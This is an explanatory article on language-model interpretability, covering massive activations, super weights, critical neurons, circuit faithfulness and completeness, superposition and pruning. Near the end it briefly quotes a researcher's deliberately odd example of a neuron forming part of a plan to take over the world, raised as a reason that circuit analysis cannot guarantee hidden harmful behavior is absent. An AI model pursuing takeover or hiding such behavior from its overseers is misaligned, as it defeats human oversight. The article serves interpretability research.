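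A massive activation can affect a token's other activations by setting their scale. Most of these models normalize a token's activations before each step by dividing them by their root mean square (the square root of the average squared activation). Suppose a token has four activations, 100, 1, 1 and 1. Their root mean square is about 50, so each 1 becomes 0.02. If an experimenter sets the 100 to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and each 1 becomes 1.15, about 58 times larger than the value later layers were trained to work with.

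This happens only at tokens with a massive activation, often the first token of the text, but attention can spread the effect to other tokens. An attention head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens, even when none of them is relevant. Many heads give most of it to the first token, which works as a default target, or *attention sink*. Suppose the first token has a score of 8 and three other tokens have 0. Each token's share is proportional to e raised to its score, so the first gets 99.9 percent. If its score drops to 0, all four get 25 percent, and the head mixes in information from three irrelevant tokens. Qin and colleagues suggest that the critical neurons they found may be connected to attention sinks, but they didn't test this.

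Another experiment, which multiplied the critical activations by different factors instead of only setting them to zero, fits the scale explanation well.

| Critical activations multiplied by | Perplexity of Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

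Multiplying one of these activations by −1 changes it twice as much as setting it to zero but does far less damage. In the four-number example, changing 100 to −100 leaves the root mean square at 50, so each 1 is still normalized to 0.02. The size of these activations therefore seems to matter more than their sign, which is what we would expect if they mainly set the scale.

### Does the collapse mean that knowledge is gone?

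A massive activation that is the same for every prompt carries almost no information about the prompt. It may matter only as a constant, like the unit in the first section whose activation always stayed close to 5. Replacing a critical activation with its usual value at the same position would be a better test of whether it carries information than removing it. Yu and colleagues did something close to this when they removed Llama-7B's super weight but restored the massive activation. Average accuracy rose from 35 to 50 percent, so a fixed number recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy.

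The recovery may have been smaller than that. On two of the seven tasks, the restored model's reported accuracy matches the intact model's to two decimal places, although its perplexity on Wikipedia text was still more than 100 times higher. Those two accuracy figures could be copying errors. On the other five tasks, the recovery was about 31 percent.

A damaged model that scores zero on a benchmark may still have the knowledge being tested. Qin and colleagues accepted only answers in a set format for multiple-choice exam questions. A model that guessed in that format would get some questions right, so a score of exactly zero means that the damaged model couldn't write a valid answer.

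Subramanian and colleagues tested OLMo-7B without requiring it to write anything. They gave it science questions with four possible answers and counted the answer with the lowest perplexity as its choice. Removing two super weights raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Guessing would get about 25 percent, so the model evidently still had much of what it needed to answer them. Not every model retains this ability, as the smaller OLMo-1B fell to 27 percent.

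They also tried to teach OLMo-1B to answer the same kind of question by training only the 4,096 weights they ranked as super weights, but its accuracy fell from 61 to 26 percent. When they trained 4,096 random weights in the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64 percent, though they ran this comparison only once. Super weights therefore seem to be a bad place to store anything new, because changing them disturbs every other computation.

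### Random and targeted removal

Random ablation can leave a model working even when removing a few specific units would disable it. Suppose a model has a million units, and losing any one of three of them disables it. An experiment that removes 100 units at random has about a 0.03 percent chance of removing at least one of the three (100 × 3 ÷ 1,000,000). Even after 1,000 such experiments, each with new random units, there is a 74 percent chance of never seeing a collapse. If the model fails only when all three are missing, as in the small Llama models, the chance of a collapse in each experiment is about one in a trillion.

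Ordinary pruning leaves super weights in place even though it removes far more than 100 weights. A super weight is large and multiplies a large input, so magnitude pruning and Wanda should both keep it. Removing half the weights at random, by contrast, would remove Llama-7B's super weight half the time.

Averages can also hide a few very bad results. In each of 100 trials, Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 random neurons from another part of Llama-3.2-1B's fully connected layers. Perplexity rose from 18 to an average of 113, but the standard deviation was 191. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a spread this large means some trials did far more damage than most. Those trials probably removed neurons that matter much more than the others.

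Randomly removing units measures how much a network depends on its typical units, while targeted removal is used to find the worst damage that losing a few units can do. If performance stays flat as random units are removed, that is good evidence that the network can do without most units, at least in small numbers, but it provides almost no information about whether a few units are essential.

### Disagreements about the cause

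Massive activations explain only part of the collapse, since restoring the massive activation in Llama-7B recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The super weight also affects the same output at every other token, which may account for some of the remaining loss.

It is also unclear whether critical neurons are just the ones with the largest activations. Lu and colleagues found LLaVA's four critical neurons by ranking neurons by activation size alone. But when Qin and colleagues tried a similar ranking on three models with about 70 billion weights, removing even the top 1,000 neurons raised perplexity only modestly. The two groups may have measured activation size differently, for example at different tokens.

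Qin and colleagues also report two results that seem to count against the scale explanation. After they removed the critical neurons from three models, the average change in the normalization values was exactly zero. Removing Llama-3.2-1B's critical neurons also still made it collapse when they took out the normalization steps in one layer at a time. But an average of exactly zero is hard to believe when the same removal transforms the model's output, unless they measured the fixed weights in those steps instead of the activations. And each run of the second test left normalization in place in every other layer.

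Researchers are still working out how massive activations arise. Yu and colleagues trace them to single weights, while *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) found that they arise through different computations at the first token and at later ones. Wang et al. also explain why the activations suddenly shrink at a particular layer. This growth and later shrinking could be why critical neurons are often near both ends of a model. Two of LLaVA's four critical neurons are in layer 1 and might help create a massive activation, and the other two are in layer 30 of 32 and might help remove it, though nobody in these studies tested that idea.

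### Would a different architecture help?

The number of critical neurons varies a lot between models, but a larger model isn't necessarily harder to disable, as the two Qwen models show. Splitting a model into more separate parts doesn't seem to be enough to protect it either. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has many alternative fully connected parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these models have a very small number of experts whose removal significantly lowers output quality, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

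Other proposals would give the model a different way to do what massive activations do. Yu and colleagues mention a learned bias inside the attention heads and special tokens at the start of the text. Qin and colleagues suggest adding parallel pathways, or penalizing a model during training for depending on too few neurons. Neither group tested its proposals.

A learned attention bias might make massive activations unnecessary but still leave the model fragile. If every attention head used the bias as its default target, removing the bias could be as damaging as removing a super weight. A design without this weakness would have to spread this function over many parts, so that the model could lose any few of them and still work.

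## Can a redundant network be explained through a few key units?

Llama-7B stops working without its super weight, but that weight doesn't explain why the model gives one answer to a question rather than another. To explain a particular behavior, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts and the connections between them that they propose as the mechanism behind it. Even in a network that can lose almost any single unit and still work, a small group of units can matter a great deal to one behavior. For some narrow behaviors in language models, a few hundred units or even a few dozen account for most of what the tested parts of the model contribute. A behavior is harder to explain when several different groups of units can each account for it, as sometimes happens.

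### The skeptical argument

A skeptic could argue as follows:

1. A few units can explain a behavior only if they matter to it.
2. A unit matters only if removing it noticeably lowers the network's accuracy.
3. In a large network, removing almost any one unit barely changes accuracy.
4. So almost no units matter, and explanations that single out a few of them are misleading.

An explanation should be about units that matter. Removing any one unit from a large network usually reduces accuracy very little, apart from the rare critical neurons in language models. But a small drop in accuracy after a single removal is weak evidence that the unit doesn't matter.

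Accuracy over all inputs combines many behaviors, so it can hide a unit's importance to one of them, as with the bed unit in the scene classifier. Removing units one at a time also misses groups that matter only together, such as the six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B predict the word after "an". A unit can therefore be part of how a network works even if the network performs well without it.

A stronger argument for skepticism is that every behavior may depend on small contributions from a large share of the network. The smallest group that accounts for a behavior might then contain hundreds of thousands of units, and a list that long wouldn't explain much. Whether this is true depends on how few units are enough to produce a behavior and how much of the behavior remains without them.

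### Two scores for a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured both for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Their basic measure is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They calculated it for the full model, for the circuit alone, for the model without the circuit, and for the model with every unit under test ablated. To ablate a unit, they fixed its activation at its mean. They then calculated two scores:

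faithfulness = (circuit alone − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

completeness = (model without the circuit − all ablated) / (full model − all ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated, a gap of 4. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, which is 3.8 above the ablated model, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, which is 0.2 above the ablated model, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

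A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because the rest of the network may contain a backup that can do the same job. The table shows a made-up case in which two units could contribute to a behavior but the proposed circuit contains only one.

| How the behavior depends on the two units | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The network doesn't use the other unit | 1 | 0 |
| The units are copies, and either is enough | 1 | 1 |
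| The units cast equal votes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The behavior needs both units | 0 | 0 |

Faithfulness is 1 whether the second unit is unused or a copy of the first, and only completeness distinguishes the two cases. When the units' contributions are purely additive, faithfulness and completeness always sum to 1. A sum well above 1 therefore suggests that the circuit and the rest of the network can partly replace each other.

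### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in the fully connected part of each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total. Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron at different positions in a sentence separately, so a sentence of six tokens has about 2.75 million candidates. Ablating each one would take too long, so they estimated its importance from pairs of sentences that differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent":

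score = (activation on the first sentence − activation on the second) × slope

The slope is how fast the logit difference changes with the neuron's activation. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores.

A slope measured at a single activation can be misleading if the neuron's effect doesn't follow a straight line. *Integrated gradients*, a common remedy, averages the slope over several activations between its values on the two sentences. Arora and colleagues got better results with *RelP*, which needs only one calculation. RelP treats some parts of the computation as constants for the current sentence, including how much attention each token gets and how much the model rescales its activations. This leaves mostly additions and multiplications.

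If a neuron multiplies two inputs that both equal x, its output is x², but the slope times x is 2x², so the neuron gets twice as much credit as it should. RelP corrects this by halving the slope at multiplications. Its approximations affect only which neurons are chosen, because Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four types of sentence. That is less than 0.01 percent of the candidates in a six-token sentence, and some of the 200 are the same neuron at different positions. For example, one neuron that responds to plural subjects appears at the subject, at the preposition after it and at the last noun before the verb. Neurons in the middle layers mostly track whether the subject is singular or plural, and those in the late layers track which form of the verb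 should come next.

For this behavior, the evidence is against the skeptic's better argument. A tiny share of the neurons is nearly enough to produce the right verb, and the other neurons can do little to produce it without them. Some behaviors may have seemed to be spread over huge numbers of units because earlier studies measured in the wrong place. Those studies often used the outputs of a layer's fully connected part, after the down projection has mixed its neurons together. When Arora and colleagues did the same, they needed circuits about 100 times larger. They found similar patterns in two Gemma 2 models.

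However, the test was narrow. All the sentences came from four templates, and Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per template and tested them on only 40 others. A circuit that got all 40 right could still have a true failure rate of several percent, since one that fails 7 percent of the time would get all 40 right about one time in 20 (0.93⁴⁰). The network might also use other neurons for more varied sentences.

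The 200 neurons aren't the whole mechanism either. By the paper's definitions, the ablations seem to apply only to neurons in the fully connected parts, which would leave every attention head working. Attention heads move information between positions, so the model needs them to carry the grammatical number of "secretaries" past "near the cars" to the position where it predicts the verb. The logit difference also compares only two words. A circuit could score perfectly while making both verb forms less likely than some unrelated word, which a measure such as KL divergence would detect.

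The connections between neurons are harder to summarize. Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons, kept only the strongest connections, and needed about 100,000 of them to reach just over 80 percent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In a second experiment, they asked a chat-trained version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons. From these they picked by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if those neurons represent Texas. Changing the "state" group didn't alter the model's top answer, so there is less evidence for that label. The resulting diagram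 shows only the 23 chosen neurons, so it leaves out more than nine-tenths of the circuit.

They also found one "say a capital" neuron with a consistent effect across the 50 questions in their dataset. Scaling its activation changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions. So even in a large model, a single neuron can sometimes strongly affect one narrow behavior.

These experiments excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuit for every dataset and at many positions. Three of the 12 are in the same places as three of the four always-on neurons that Shilov and colleagues left active when they tested the "an" group. Explanations of specific behaviors may therefore assume the presence of a few neurons that the model uses for almost everything.

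### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a smaller group of neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They found that when the model is asked a question such as "What is six months after August?", it first adds the numbers (6 + 8 = 14), then converts 14 to February. The model uses many of the same neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

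To find these neurons, Feucht and colleagues first looked for a small set of directions in the model's activations that carries the answer. They adjusted the directions until copying the values along them from one prompt to another changed the answer as predicted. The results suggested that the model combines the two numbers in layer 18. They then kept the neurons in that layer whose outgoing weights aligned strongly with the answer's directions. For ordinary sums, this left 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of those in the layer's fully connected part.

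Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent. Zeroing all the other neurons in that part of the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. So the 28 are necessary for most sums and nearly sufficient within their layer, although the rest of the model still has to supply the numbers and turn the result into a word. With only these 28 left in that part of the layer, most of the model's errors were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons.

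The 28 neurons form groups that respond differently to the sum. Each group's activations repeat as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A group with a period of 10 responds in the same way to 4, 14 and 24, so it tracks the last digit. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods of 5, 10 and 20 all indicate that dividing 22 by their period leaves a remainder of 2, and the group with a period of 2 indicates that the sum is even. On questions about months, when Feucht and colleagues ablated only the two neurons with a period of 2, the model's predictions shifted towards neighboring answers, from even to odd or from odd to even. As in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic, each neuron contributes part of the information needed to pick out the answer.

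Ablation can show that neurons matter for sums without confirming this account of what they compute. Feucht and colleagues therefore tested whether copying the model's internal answer to the question about August into an unrelated sum would make it output 14, as it should if the model calculates 6 + 8. Across the questions about months, the model gave the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and it never answered with a month. When the copied values came from questions the model had answered incorrectly, they still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of tests. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model could calculate 30 but failed to convert it into the right month.

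That experiment copied values along directions, not the activations of the 28 neurons, so it supports the explanation of the computation more than the exact list of neurons. A different method supports much of the list. Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 by their own estimate of importance, and the top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for sums and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to weekdays. A random set of 40 neurons would include about 0.1 of the 28 on average.

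### Are neurons the right parts to explain?

These studies explain networks in terms of single neurons, but many researchers have doubted that a neuron has one meaning. A 2023 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread argues for using learned features instead. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. It can do this through *superposition*, in which each feature has its own combination of neurons. This works if only a few features are active at a time.

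For example, two neurons can represent three features as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. The neurons' activations are (1, 0) when feature A is active, (−0.5, 0.87) for feature B, and (−0.5, −0.87) for feature C. A later unit can detect A by adding the two activations with weights of 1 and 0, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C. If the unit replaces negative numbers with zero, it responds only to A. But the first neuron helps represent all three features, so describing it alone would be confusing, and ablating it would disturb all three.

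If networks work like this, researchers need to separate the features before they can explain the network. They often do this by training a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. But the autoencoder only approximates those activations, so an explanation based on its features leaves something out. In Arora and colleagues' agreement tests, neurons chosen with RelP formed circuits about as small and faithful as those built from autoencoder features.

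In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main function. (A pole seems to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) He calls his view a working hypothesis.

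The size of the change is hard to judge. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this isn't directly comparable with the 90 percent for Qwen3-32B, a different model studied with different tools. For GPT-2 XL itself, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives Cammarata's new estimate as about 70 percent, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a large increase, but it depends on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still mix unrelated concepts.

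*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model increased its loss by only 2.9 percent. The model may still need nearly all of its neurons over a whole text, because a neuron that is weakly active on one token may be strongly active on the next.

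In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, as we'd expect if facts depend on many small contributions. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. If this holds more widely, a behavior spread over many neurons could still be understandable, although the explanation would be longer.

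### Does pruning make a network easier to explain?

Pruning removes the weights a network can do without, so the remaining network might be easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They pruned ResNet-50 in rounds and retrained it on ImageNet after each one, using the rewinding method from lottery-ticket experiments.

They then tested 2,048 units near the end of the network on images in which people had labeled every pixel. For each unit, they marked the areas where its activation was unusually high and compared them with the areas labeled as, say, "dog". They divided the overlap by the total area covered by either, and counted the unit as interpretable if the result was above 0.05. This threshold is low. If the area marked for a unit and the area labeled "dog" are each 100 pixels and share only 10, the score is 10/190 = 0.053, and the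 unit counts as interpretable.

The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until the network had less than 16.8 percent of its weights left, when its accuracy also began to fall. So these units didn't need the removed weights, but removing them didn't make the network more interpretable either. With 11 percent of the weights left, nearly 80 percent of the original interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those responded to the same concept. This means only a little over half of the original interpretable units stayed interpretable and responded to the same concept (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The retrained network was similar to the original, but it wouldn't be a reliable guide to what each unit in the original did.

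This experiment measured whether single units match human concepts, not whether the network's connections are easier to follow. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, a 2024 study of GoogLeNet, found that the effect on interpretability depends on how the weights are pruned. It also notes that its interpretability measure isn't always meaningful for networks with low accuracy.

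Other studies have examined whether pruning divides a network into *modules*, groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that training and pruning made small image classifiers more modular than networks with random starting weights, and often more modular than random networks with the same distribution of weights. But modular connections don't guarantee a simpler computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) finds that pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular but did not make its computation more modular.

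A more radical approach is to make the network sparse from the start. As evidence that this helps interpretability, Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Gao and colleagues trained transformers to have sparse weights. If each neuron has only a few connections, there are fewer routes to trace, and the 100,000 connections in the agreement circuit might shrink to few enough for a person to read.

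A sparse network is likely to be less capable than an ordinary one, because it has fewer weights to work with and may be harder to train. For example, Liu and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with fewer weights was less accurate than one pruned to the same size after ordinary training. A sparse model may also perform a task through a simple circuit while an ordinary model performs it in another way, so the circuit may not explain the ordinary model. Similarly, a retrained ticket may use a different solution from the network it came from.

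### More than one circuit can fit

Testing a circuit for completeness can reveal a hidden backup, but it can't rule out other circuits that also fit the evidence. The possibility of several such circuits is a bigger problem for explaining a network through a few units than the little harm done by removing a single unit.

Someone who had found only one effective pair among the six "an" neurons might have mistaken it for the mechanism. The pair in layers 5 and 14 could do almost everything the six do together, and the pair in layers 5 and 12 came close. The second pair did at least as well as three of the five pairs that include the layer 14 neuron, the strongest of the six.

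Removing neurons in pairs helps, but the tests for necessity and sufficiency still can't determine whether the mechanism has three neurons or six. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 did slightly too little damage for Shilov and colleagues to call the pair necessary, but removing the neuron in layer 12 as well did more than enough. Those three neurons are probably also sufficient, since two of them nearly were. The full set of six neurons also passes both tests.

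The smallest group that passes is enough to produce the behavior, but it leaves out neurons that the intact model uses. Listing every neuron that contributes gives a better guide to how the model normally produces the behavior, though the list will include some neurons the model doesn't need. As with winning tickets, finding one small group that can produce the behavior doesn't show that the network relies on that group alone.

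Researchers can also describe the same kind of neuron in different ways. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues explained arithmetic as a set of rough rules about ranges and digits. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues explained addition through repeating patterns. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 fits both descriptions, since it follows a rule about the last digit and its response repeats with a period of 10. Ablating it would do the same damage whichever description is right.

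Researchers could choose between the descriptions by finding cases where the predictions differ. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 might detect that range or have a period of 100. It should respond to results between 250 and 280 only if it has the period.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to change the word after "an" might succeed with any of several groups, but someone who wants to be sure that a model will never do something harmful needs to know that nothing else in it can produce that behavior. Neel Nanda has a related worry, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they haven't missed anything. His deliberately odd example is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when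 it is active together with a representation of socks.

### What a good explanation should survive

No single ablation can establish that a few units explain a behavior, but several tests together can rule out the most common mistakes.

| Test | Mistake it can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the proposed units | The units matter but aren't enough | Addition accuracy stays at 86% with 28 neurons in layer 18 |
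| Remove only the proposed units | The rest of the network has a backup | Completeness is near 0 for the agreement circuit |
| Repeat both tests with random groups of the same size | The group passed by luck | Shuffled communities passed on far fewer prompts than real ones |
| Use new kinds of input | The units work only for one template | The addition neurons also mattered for questions with new wording |
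| Test smaller groups and combinations | Another group explains the behavior equally well | Several pairs of "an" neurons are nearly sufficient |
| Change the units and predict the new output | The units matter, but their description is wrong | Suppressing "Texas" neurons produces another state's capital |

Researchers should report results separately for each kind of input. They should also measure more than the difference between two chosen answers, and check whether the result depends on whether they replace activations with zero, their mean or values from another input. Arora and colleagues, for instance, repeated some of their agreement tests with zero instead of the mean and reached the same overall conclusions.

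An explanation should also state which parts of the network kept running during the tests. If most of the model was working normally, as it was in the tests of the 28 addition neurons, researchers still have to explain where the tested step gets its input and how later layers use the result.
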